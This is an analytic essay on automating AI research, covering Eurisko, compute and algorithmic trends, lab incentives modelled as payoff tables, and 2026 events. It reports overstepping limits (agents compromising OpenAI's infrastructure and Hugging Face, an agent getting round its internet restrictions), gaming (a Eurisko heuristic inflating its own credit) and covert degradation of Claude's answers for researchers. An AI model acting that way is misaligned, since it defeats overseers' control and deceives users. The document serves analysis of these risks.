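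Eurisko grew out of the failure of an earlier program. According to George Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), Lenat's Automated Mathematician began with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking for extreme examples of an interesting concept. By combining and modifying concepts, it arrived at arithmetic, prime numbers and a famous unproved conjecture about them. After about 200 discoveries its progress slowed, and the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat decided that heuristics written for sets worked poorly for numbers, and that the program needed to improve its heuristics as well as its concepts.

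Eurisko therefore stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so that one heuristic could modify another. The program tried out the new versions, recorded how they performed and adjusted their "worth" accordingly. This was a deliberate attempt to build a program that got better at making discoveries, and the discussion site LessWrong calls it one of the first to improve itself recursively.

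Eurisko's most famous success came in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of up to 100 ships, each with about 50 features to choose. Eurisko simulated some 10,000 battles and came up with a strange fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured. The fleet won the American championship in 1981, and a new one won in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), the first victory took 1,300 hours of computing on a Xerox workstation and a lot of human help. Lenat went through the results every morning, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%.

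Lenat acknowledged that Eurisko had found loopholes in the rules rather than truths about naval design. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 on board, which was still enough to run the ship.

Eurisko did much less well at improving itself. Lenat gave it descriptions of parts of its own code, and it searched for places where a fast way of comparing two objects could replace a slow one. The replacements occasionally improved the code, but most were bugs. Lenat also hoped that the program could usefully rewrite the code that controlled what it did next, but he reports that this "always resulted in bugs". In mathematics, it produced 11 valuable new heuristics in about 500 hours of running, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory.

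The scoring system also caused trouble. One new heuristic soon had almost the highest possible worth, and Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever the program made a promising conjecture, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it shared the credit. He eventually had to prevent the program from changing a small part of its code. More than forty years later, Si and colleagues had to lock their evaluation settings for much the same reason.

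### Later attempts, and whether they came too early

Later researchers had far more computing power and narrower aims. In 2017, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google presented a neural architecture search method in which one neural network designs others and learns from how well they perform. They trained 12,800 candidate designs on 800 GPUs. The best had an error rate of 3.65% on a standard set of small images, 0.09 percentage points lower than that of a comparable network designed by people.

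Automated machine learning is the broader attempt to let software make the choices that engineers usually make. Google's AutoML-Zero went furthest in 2020, when it built whole learning algorithms out of basic mathematical operations. It rediscovered a simple neural network and a training method that people had been using for decades.

Researchers have also tried to automate optimiser design. VeLO, from 2022, is a neural network that acts as the optimiser and needs no tuning by hand, but training it took about 4,000 months of computing on Google's specialised chips. A year later, another Google team searched over short programs and found an optimiser called Lion. It cut the computation needed to train some image-generating models by a factor of up to 2.3, and performed similarly to or better than the standard optimiser on language models.

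Some of these results were useful, but none led to a series of further improvements. That could mean that automating AI research is hard, or that the researchers had inadequate tools. Lenat's account partly supports both explanations. He found that learning new heuristics was much harder than he had expected, and the Automated Mathematician's falling success rate looks like diminishing returns. But he also attributed the failures to specific causes. He said that large programs are so intricate that a random change will usually break them, and he blamed Eurisko's trouble with its control code on its limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works.

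Language models have since removed much of that obstacle, because a model that can read a program, predict what a change will do and correct its own errors doesn't change code at random. This supports the view that Eurisko came too early, at least as an explanation for why it couldn't rewrite its own code. It doesn't show whether a program that programs well would also keep finding worthwhile ideas.

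The effort was also small. Eurisko was largely one man's project, and Lenat never released the code in his lifetime, so others couldn't easily build on it. The later searches used much more computing power, but most covered a single component rather than research as a whole. A more accurate premise would be that, until recently, almost nobody made a large effort to automate AI research with systems that could program well.

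If the tools were inadequate, the attainable level of skill was low, so decades of neglect didn't create an overhang of decades' worth of easy gains. In September 2021, Christiano considered Codex a radically better demonstration than earlier coding assistants but still not useful, though Yudkowsky had seen programmers who disagreed. By 2025, Paleka thought the whole industry was concentrating on coding and AI research. If those dates are right, any large overhang had only about four years to build up.

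## Gains that come without anyone aiming at them

The argument from lack of effort relies on the assumption that AI gets better at research only slowly when nobody is trying to improve its research ability. On the opposite view, AI would keep improving quickly and become useful for AI research even if every laboratory stopped trying to automate its own work. Larger training runs improve many skills at once. Customers pay for coding tools, and AI research involves a lot of code. Better AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips.

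### Larger training runs

A language model learns to predict all kinds of text, so the training run that teaches it to continue a legal contract also teaches it to continue a Python program or a paper about training language models. A larger run usually makes it better at all of these. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky remarked that with GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, "a whole bunch of stuff just seemed to simultaneously click".

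The gains follow compute fairly regularly. Using Epoch AI's data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of training compute is associated with a gain of about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This relationship has roughly held as compute has grown by many orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) describes AI progress as "dominated by scale".

Skills don't all improve at exactly the same rate, though. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the index overall and 170 on maths, but only 164 on software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall but 167 on software engineering. The two companies probably chose to train on different things. Still, the best overall score has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate the three-point gap in software engineering equals about eleven weeks of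 progress.

Timing is a bigger problem for the idea that scale explains everything. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but the 14-point annual rise began only in September 2024, with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI puts the rise for other models at 6 points a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho also notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the likelier explanation.

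So recent progress probably depended a lot on developers choosing what their models should practise. Any help with AI research may still have been a by-product, but it didn't come from scale alone.

### Customers who want code

Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to find out why its payment page crashes. The agent has to read unfamiliar code, run it, interpret the error, change something and try again. A researcher whose training run crashed needs much the same help. A company that trains its agent to do this work for shops will therefore have an agent its own researchers can use, whether or not it intended this.

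Laboratories use these tools heavily. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 report by OpenAI that the share of its research compute spent running models to write code internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share may have been tiny, so the increase shows rapid adoption but does not necessarily show a large contribution to research. Epoch AI found a smaller change in the work on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Contributors merged code representing a very high level of effort on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. Epoch AI considers this a sign that AI was helping, though other factors, such as changes in the team, could also have raised output.

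Neither figure shows how OpenAI's models acquired the skill, though the coding market alone would probably have produced good coding agents.

Customers have much less use for research judgement than for coding skill. A shop never asks its coding agent whether a training method that worked on a small model is worth testing on a large one, so commercial demand for code is no particular reason to expect AI to develop that judgement.

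### Revenue that buys more compute

Better AI can also lead to still better AI without any AI doing research. A company trains a better model, more people pay for it, and the company spends the money on chips to train an even better one. The algorithms need not change. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in the most elaborate version of their model and say such effects are "self-evidently already occurring" within individual companies.

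The loop's strength depends on two elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Here, one elasticity measures how much capabilities respond to training compute, and the other how much revenue responds to capabilities. Multiplying them gives the percentage by which revenue rises when training compute rises by 1%:

loop strength = (response of revenue to capabilities) × (response of capabilities to compute)

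Suppose the company always spends the same share of its revenue on new chips. If doubling its compute more than doubles its revenue, the loop strength is above 1. Each year's purchase is a larger fraction of the chips the company already has, so growth speeds up. If doubling compute raises revenue by only half, the company still grows, but by a smaller percentage each year.

Money can feed back in other ways too. More use of AI produces more data, which improves the next AI system. Revenue also pays for experiments and for running AI systems that help with research, although this works by improving algorithms. In the model, the strengths of the economic loops add to the strength of the loop in which AI improves algorithms, and progress accelerates by itself if the total exceeds 1. A revenue loop that is too weak on its own could therefore still bring the total above 1.

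Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate how strong the economic loops are, but the figures they report allow a rough calculation. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with Anthropic among the exceptions, while the best index score has risen by 14 points a year. At those rates, the 4.5-point gain associated with a doubling of compute would accompany a revenue increase of about 40%, which implies a loop strength of about 0.5. This is only a guess at the order of magnitude. It attributes all revenue growth to better models, though some customers would have signed up anyway, and it ignores the years that businesses may take to use a model's abilities.

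The loop looks even weaker across the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

For now, outside investors pay for most of what the laboratories spend, betting on future revenue. Their money can make compute grow much faster than sales would allow, but they could stop investing if their expectations fall. Some of them are presumably betting on automated AI research, in which case even this source of growth partly depends on someone trying to make AI better at building AI.

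### How much progress would remain

Even if AI contributed nothing to AI research, companies would still buy chips, and human researchers would still find better algorithms. One can estimate how fast AI would improve by multiplying the yearly growth in training compute by the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency. The result is the growth in effective compute, which is the compute someone using last year's methods would need to match this year's model.

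Growth in training compute is the better known of the two. Epoch AI estimates it at about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence range of four- to sixfold. Most of this comes from higher spending, with training costs growing 3.5-fold a year. The performance each dollar of AI chips buys has also risen about 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying these rates gives compute growth of 5.2-fold a year.

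Estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency vary much more. The common figure of threefold a year comes from a 2024 study. Ho describes its findings in *Algorithmic progress in language models* and concludes that better algorithms had contributed less than larger training runs over the previous decade. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold, including a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In his later article, Ho puts his best guess at tenfold once training after pretraining is included. His 80% range runs from twofold to fiftyfold, and he admits that it might change from day to day. Across the published pretraining estimates he reviews, the error bars run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

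Some of the highest figures measure something slightly different. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach a given level. It estimates that this amount falls 16- to 60-fold per year. That rate may overstate how quickly the frontier would advance, because developers who are catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation.

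If compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Because the two factors multiply, their contributions must be compared on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of 5 is 0.70 and the logarithm of 3 is 0.48, so compute accounts for 0.70 out of 1.18, or 59%. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of algorithmic progress. Its last column assumes, for illustration, that AI help has already doubled the pace of algorithmic research. Without that help, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to the square root of 3, or about 1.7-fold.

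| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Progress left with compute growth alone | Progress left without AI help, if AI has doubled the pace of algorithmic research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 70% | 85% |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 59% | 80% |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 41% | 71% |
| 50-fold | 250-fold | 29% | 65% |

Using four- or sixfold growth in compute instead of fivefold changes the third column by only a few percentage points. So even if AI systems had found every recent algorithmic improvement, between 30% and 70% of progress would remain without them. On the more reasonable assumption in the last column, at least 65% would remain. The threefold estimate is also based on models released up to 2023, before coding agents were very useful, so people must have produced nearly all of that progress.

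### What the sum leaves out

Compute may not keep growing fivefold a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also estimates that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Without that third, compute would grow about 2.9-fold a year instead of fivefold. If compute grew only 2.5-fold and efficiency still tripled, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year, which is about three quarters of the current pace on a logarithmic scale.

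The laboratories have some room to avoid this, because their compute could grow faster than the world's supply for a while if they took a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. Epoch AI expects the main trends to continue to 2030.

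The sum also treats compute and algorithms as independent, and they probably aren't. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models, which accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and estimated that other innovations added less than another tenfold. Much of the remaining gap seems to come from algorithms that help more as training runs get larger. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in their smaller training runs and 26 times in runs that used 30 times the compute.

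The largest of these gains are extrapolations, because the experiments used at most a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a frontier model. But if the pattern holds, some measured algorithmic progress results from buying more chips, and would slow if growth in compute slowed. The table would then understate how much compute matters and how much such a slowdown would reduce progress.

"Algorithmic efficiency" also includes better data, which Ho thinks accounts for most of the gains. Much of that data is aimed at particular tasks, and companies spend billions of dollars a year on it, including on training environments. The calculation therefore can't show what would happen if developers stopped aiming at anything, because it removes only AI's own contribution to research and leaves in place a lot of deliberate human work on coding, maths and other tasks the laboratories care about.

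### Dangerous AI before much self-improvement

If most progress can continue without AI researchers, AI might become dangerous before it does much to improve itself. This possibility is awkward for people who spent years warning about recursive self-improvement. Ngo and others criticised Yudkowsky for concentrating on the subject. Nate Soares of MIRI, writing with Bensinger, replied in 2022 in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* that the critics had forgotten the argument's purpose.

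In their account, most people around 2008 either ignored advanced AI or thought it would never get far beyond human abilities. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected computing to improve at its usual rate even after AI could contribute to AI research. The economist Robin Hanson thought that human power came from culture, so a superintelligent machine could not outstrip everyone else. Self-improvement was an argument against such views because it was a way for a sufficiently capable AI to rapidly leave people behind. The argument didn't depend on self-improvement coming before every other dangerous ability.

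Soares and Bensinger say that the past decade changed their expectations, and they now think "humans might be able to fumble their way to AGI" (artificial general intelligence) that can do extraordinary things before it improves itself much. An AI with a complicated, messy design might learn enough nanotechnology to kill everyone before it understood its own workings. They still see a decent chance that self-improvement will matter early on.

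One commenter objected that this history is oversimplified. MIRI, then known as the Singularity Institute, had planned to build a self-improving "seed AI" itself, so self-improvement was a practical goal as well as an argument. The objection seems fair, but it concerns what MIRI used to believe and doesn't make the new possibility any less likely.

Christiano replied that there was no need to explain the order of events by "fumbling", because improving AI is just one of the things people do. If AI became roughly as good as people at most work, it should overtake them at AI research at around the same time. He expected progress to be uneven and, using made-up numbers, gave 50% confidence that AI would surpass people on 15–60% of tasks before it did so at AI research. He also expected people to keep contributing to the parts of research that AI did badly, so progress would speed up over years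 rather than suddenly.

He expected that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research and development, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields. His median guess was about $1 trillion. Soares answered that his view didn't depend on self-improvement. He expected AI to cross some threshold that opens up many abilities at once, as he believes humans did and chimps did not.

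In Christiano's picture, AI gains research ability as part of a general advance, which fits the by-product case. But he also expected companies to apply a good deal of their AI to AI research, which he thought would by then be a very important part of the economy.

### On purpose or by accident

Christiano and Yudkowsky had agreed on something similar the year before. In his essay on takeoff, Christiano considered the objection that AGI would be a side effect of other work, so few people would invest in it beforehand and it might arrive suddenly. He answered that people would see it coming and invest heavily. In their exchange, Yudkowsky was mostly indifferent to this passage. He had never expected AGI to be a side effect, except that work on other things would produce some of the necessary technology. He thought it "rather easier to build an AGI on purpose than by accident".

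They disagreed about almost everything else in the essay, so their agreement on this point is some evidence for it. But the point concerns general intelligence, which a laboratory could pursue on purpose while producing AI research skill by accident. Yudkowsky also expected the decisive system to be a research prototype, well ahead of anything on sale. If he is right, that system is unlikely to be a coding product built for customers.

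Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, challenges the by-product case most directly. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he writes that AI researchers solve problems in a field when they focus on it, "not really by accident". As evidence, he notes that leading models typically score 0–5% on a new, difficult test, and their successors soon score above 20%. He says these jumps, which can look like a rapid rise in general intelligence, happen because laboratories treat the popular tests as training goals. They can't train on the actual questions, so they pay thousands to millions of dollars for new data that looks practically identical.

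This is good evidence that focused work produces gains, but weaker evidence that gains don't also come by accident. Laboratories choose targets they expect to reach, and researchers have less reason to notice or publish an improvement in something they weren't measuring. Lambert himself reports that, while training a group of models called Tülu 3, he and his colleagues found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved maths and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find, and says that carry-over between skills does happen but is hard to track.

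Lambert's claim does little to weaken the argument that better coding leads to AI progress, because laboratories do focus on coding and only the benefit to AI research is accidental. He separately doubts that benefit, because getting better at programming problems doesn't seem to him like the kind of training that would give a model scientific perspective, and he thinks it could just as easily narrow the model's abilities.

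The by-product case is therefore strongest in showing that AI improves even when nobody is trying to make it better at building AI. Most of the current pace would probably continue without any help from AI systems doing research. The case that AI becomes good at AI research without targeted training is convincing for engineering but weak for choosing what to investigate. The evidence is least conclusive on acceleration. Effective compute that grows 15-fold every year grows very fast but at a steady rate, and nobody has shown that the revenue loop is strong enough to increase that rate.

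## Why laboratories try, and what restrains them

AI progress would probably continue at most of its current pace even if AI systems did no research, but companies have good reasons to automate research anyway, mostly to do with money and competition. Yet the same companies have begun to ask for ways to slow down, and some have paused parts of their own training.

### What a laboratory stands to gain

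Skilled AI researchers are scarce and expensive. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of them current or former staff of frontier companies. One interviewee suggested that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. That was a guess, but even a much lower ratio would make automation attractive, because a company can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow but can't copy an experienced researcher. A professor in the same study expected that once AI could run whole research cycles, people would become the bottleneck and companies would "try to remove the humans, by all means".

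Faster research also gives a laboratory a lead that grows. In an invented example, two laboratories start level and each triples its algorithmic efficiency every year. One then doubles its research speed, so it fits two triplings into each year and gains ninefold. Its methods are 3 times as efficient as its rival's after one year, 9 times after two and 27 times after three, although its research speed rose only once. In practice the lead would grow more slowly, because rivals copy ideas and hire each other's staff.

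AI models also go out of date quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of the company's current revenue. If Anthropic took six months longer than its competitors to release its next model, it could lose a large part of its sales, though some customers would presumably stay with the older one. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company has also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. It needs rapid growth to pay for that.

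Another incentive is that AI researchers are building a tool for their own job. Developers who train a model to practise law need lawyers to judge its work, whereas an AI researcher can give a model a bug that stopped a training run in the morning and find out by lunchtime whether its fix works. OpenAI's staff noticed that models were helping even without a formal test. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. However, this quick feedback mostly helps with engineering rather than with deciding what to investigate.

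Coding products help pay for all this, but they also compete with research for chips. Ten of the people Field and colleagues interviewed pointed out that computing used to serve customers is not available for research. Twelve expected companies to keep their best research models away from rivals. But ten thought the need for money would push companies to sell these models, and a start-up founder said laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep the models for internal use and a fifth expected a public release.

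Finally, automated research might make AI safer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a related reason in *An Alien Mind* (2026). The strongest argument he sees for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other AI systems.

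Automation may help safety research less than it helps other research. Chan and colleagues point out that safety is harder to measure than capabilities, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. Pachocki himself says that current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones. So a laboratory that automates research for the sake of safety may speed up its capabilities work more than its safety work, unless it reserves people and computing for safety.

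### The goals they have announced

OpenAI has set the clearest targets. In autumn 2025 it said it wanted an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and an automated researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 it reported that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defines an intern as a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decide what to research and which results to pursue.

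In an essay published the same day, Pachocki writes that OpenAI is focusing its research on recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He adds that OpenAI could probably make its models better at mathematics research if it tried harder, but it prioritizes recursive self-improvement and automating alignment research, the study of how to make AI do what people intend. This is unusually direct evidence of deliberate effort, because Pachocki names something OpenAI is giving up.

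The same example also shows how far a skill can improve without being the top priority. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. This only weakly supports the by-product view, because laboratories do train models on maths, even if their main aim isn't to produce mathematicians.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has not named a date, but its plans are similar. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core of the business plan, and says that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes the amended filing, in which Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A company selling shares has reasons both to sound ambitious and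 to list every risk, so neither statement shows exactly how close Anthropic is to recursive self-improvement.

Google DeepMind's early statements were vaguer. Chan and colleagues note that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away". In Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, he describes research into models that keep learning after their training ends, but such a model could learn about its users for years without helping to design its successor. Google's leaders have since been more explicit, according to *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist. Co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", and chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors two weeks later that AI was already speeding up training.

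Other researchers have founded companies to make AI better at building AI. Jeff Clune, who has long studied algorithms that generate AI, co-founded Recursive Superintelligence. Richard Socher, the chief executive of You.com, told Axios that he had started a company to "close that loop", since "AI is code, and AI can code". Bloomberg reported that he was seeking hundreds of millions of dollars for the company at a valuation of about $4 billion.

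### Is self-improving AI inevitable?

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune says he has lost sleep over the dangers. He continues because he expects the benefits, such as cures for all diseases, to outweigh the risks, and because he thinks self-improving methods can find and repair weaknesses in AI systems. He also believes that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so the best he can do is help make it safe.

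If "self-improving" only means that AI contributes to building AI, it already exists and Clune is right. The claim is much less certain for AI that designs its successor without people. Nobody has built such a system, so nobody knows how hard it is. Given the incentives, somebody will almost certainly want to build one. But frontier training takes so many chips and so much money that few companies can do it, and a determined government could probably find them. Whether governments will choose to stop them is an unsettled political question.

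Even if self-improving AI is bound to come eventually, its date isn't fixed. A start-up that brings it forward by a year gives people a year less to prepare. So joining the effort isn't necessarily harmless just because the technology is inevitable.

Clune's reasoning also treats everyone else's choices as fixed. If every researcher reasons this way, they all build the technology because each expects the others to, so the belief is partly self-fulfilling. Pachocki's more cautious claim fits the evidence better. He thinks the current path leads to recursive self-improvement, but that people "need to make a conscious choice on how to proceed". Someone who shares Clune's hopes for the technology could accept this and still join his company.

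### Two laboratories and a choice

If each laboratory builds because it expects the others to, they may all end up worse off. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the industry's position this way. Suppose laboratories A and B must each choose whether to automate AI research or hold back, and each gives every outcome a score that reflects both profit and safety. The numbers below are invented, and each cell gives A's score followed by B's.

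| | B automates | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A automates** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **A holds back** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

If laboratory B automates, laboratory A scores 1 by automating and 0 by holding back. If B holds back, A scores 4 by automating and 3 by holding back. A does better by automating in either case, and the same is true of B. Both therefore automate and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had held back. A promise to hold back wouldn't help, because each would gain by breaking it.

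Now suppose that a laboratory that automates while the other holds back loses 2 points, perhaps through fines or reduced access to chips.

| | B automates | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A automates** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **A holds back** | 0, 2 | 3, 3 |

If A expects B to hold back, A now does better by holding back too, because it scores 3 instead of 2, so joint restraint is stable. But if A expects B to automate, A still does better by automating, because it scores 1 instead of 0, so the race is also stable. The outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

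The penalty also has to be likely. If the chance of detection is *p*, a laboratory that breaks the agreement scores 4 − 2*p* on average, which is below 3 only if *p* is above one half. A government could remove the need for trust by applying the same penalty even when both laboratories automate. Each would then score 1 − 2*p* on average in a race. If *p* is above one half, this is below zero, so each laboratory would do better to hold back whatever the other did.

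Repeated play can sometimes restrain laboratories without a penalty. If they play the original game every quarter and never cooperate again after a breach, a laboratory that cheats gains 1 point immediately but loses 2 in every later quarter, so a patient laboratory would hold back. This stops working if a quarter's head start compounds into a permanent lead, because the laboratory that cheated may no longer need anyone's cooperation. This is one reason restraint may be harder in AI research than in other kinds of competition.

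The real situation is also more complicated than the tables. Several companies are competing, and Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear losing the lead to China if they slow down alone. Some participants may not see a dilemma. A laboratory that shares Clune's view of the benefits might rate racing above joint restraint, and better detection would then give it no reason to sign an agreement.

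According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. This protects OpenAI from being the only company to hold back, but it also means that if one company is careless, others could follow.

### Asking for a brake

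Since mid-2026, people inside the laboratories have asked for a way to change these incentives. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development and included itself among the companies that should prepare for a slowdown (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

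They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to back international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. Such tools could raise the chance of detecting a breach, which matters greatly in the payoff tables.

OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. It said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*. We can't tell from the letter alone whether a company that endorses it sincerely wants restraint. A company that does, but can't risk going first, would ask for a brake that doesn't exist. So could a company that only wants to carry on meanwhile, since asking requires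 it to give up nothing.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators whatever others did, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to do the same. Anthropic did not commit to slowing down. Mowshowitz finds the same position in Anthropic's S-1 filing, which treats pacing as something for the whole industry to do or not at all. Three days after Amodei's essay, Martin wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

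The calls grew louder in November, after METR published a study of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, who had long argued for a gradual takeoff, now thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, argued in a personal capacity against banning the use of AI to improve AI, partly because safety researchers also depend on it. He distinguishes "weak recursion", meaning recursive self-improvement in its loosest sense, from "strong recursion", which is fully autonomous. He does want laws that keep people in control of AI development, and he supports audits and embedded evaluators.

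Ball's distinction is clear at the extremes but harder to apply in between. A company could hand decisions to AI one at a time until its researchers still approved everything but directed very little. A rule against strong recursion would need a way to measure how much control people still had, and Ball insists that they should be in control "not just in name but in actual fact".

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

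The laboratories have sometimes held back without waiting for an agreement. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some other research continued. In a post of 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

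OpenAI went further in September, when an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India reported that the company announced a pause on all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and on any use of them with tools. The pause apparently did not last very long. According to therandomarchivist, by 17 November OpenAI had published a safety report on a newer model, Astra 6.2, and rated the model's ability to improve AI as "High".

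These pauses show that a company can hold back alone for a few weeks, contrary to the simplest version of the payoff table. A short delay harms a company much less than falling permanently behind, and a laboratory whose agents attack other companies has its own reasons to stop them. But both companies were responding to security problems rather than trying to slow the automation of research, and longer pauses would set them back further. 80,000 Hours also reports that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

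### Anthropic's limits on Fable 5

Anthropic has also tried to stop other people from using its models to speed up frontier AI research. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it built in measures to make the model less useful for tasks such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. Its stated reason was the models' growing ability to "accelerate their own development." Its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models, but it argued that technical limits would avoid helping those most willing to break the rules. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) collects the relevant passages in *Quoting Jeremy Howard*.

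At first, users would not have known that Claude was giving them weaker answers. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes how Anthropic apologised after an outcry from researchers and promised to make the limits visible. The limits remain, but Fortune (2026) reports that flagged requests now go to the older Opus 4.8 and that users can see when this happens.

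Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic had the policy backwards. If it really wanted to slow recursive self-improvement, he argued, it should let everyone except itself use its best model for frontier research. The leader would then stop advancing and the others would catch up. (Howard himself opposes a slowdown and wants to spread the technology as widely as possible.)

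His proposal wouldn't necessarily stop the frontier from advancing. Anthropic's researchers could still improve their models without Fable 5, and a rival that caught up could then pull ahead. But he is right that the existing policy doesn't restrain Anthropic. In terms of the payoff table, the policy makes automation less useful only to others. It may still reduce the danger from reckless developers if they can't get similar help from another model.

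### Where Astra's computing went

OpenAI inadvertently produced some evidence of what happens when a company restrains only part of its work. On 7 August, it found signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and restricted work on the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing it allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

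These percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2%. For every 100 chips on Astra-class models before the restriction, those models lost about 59 and other models gained about 50. Since that gain was a 17.2% increase, the other models must already have had about 290. The total therefore fell from roughly 390 to 380.

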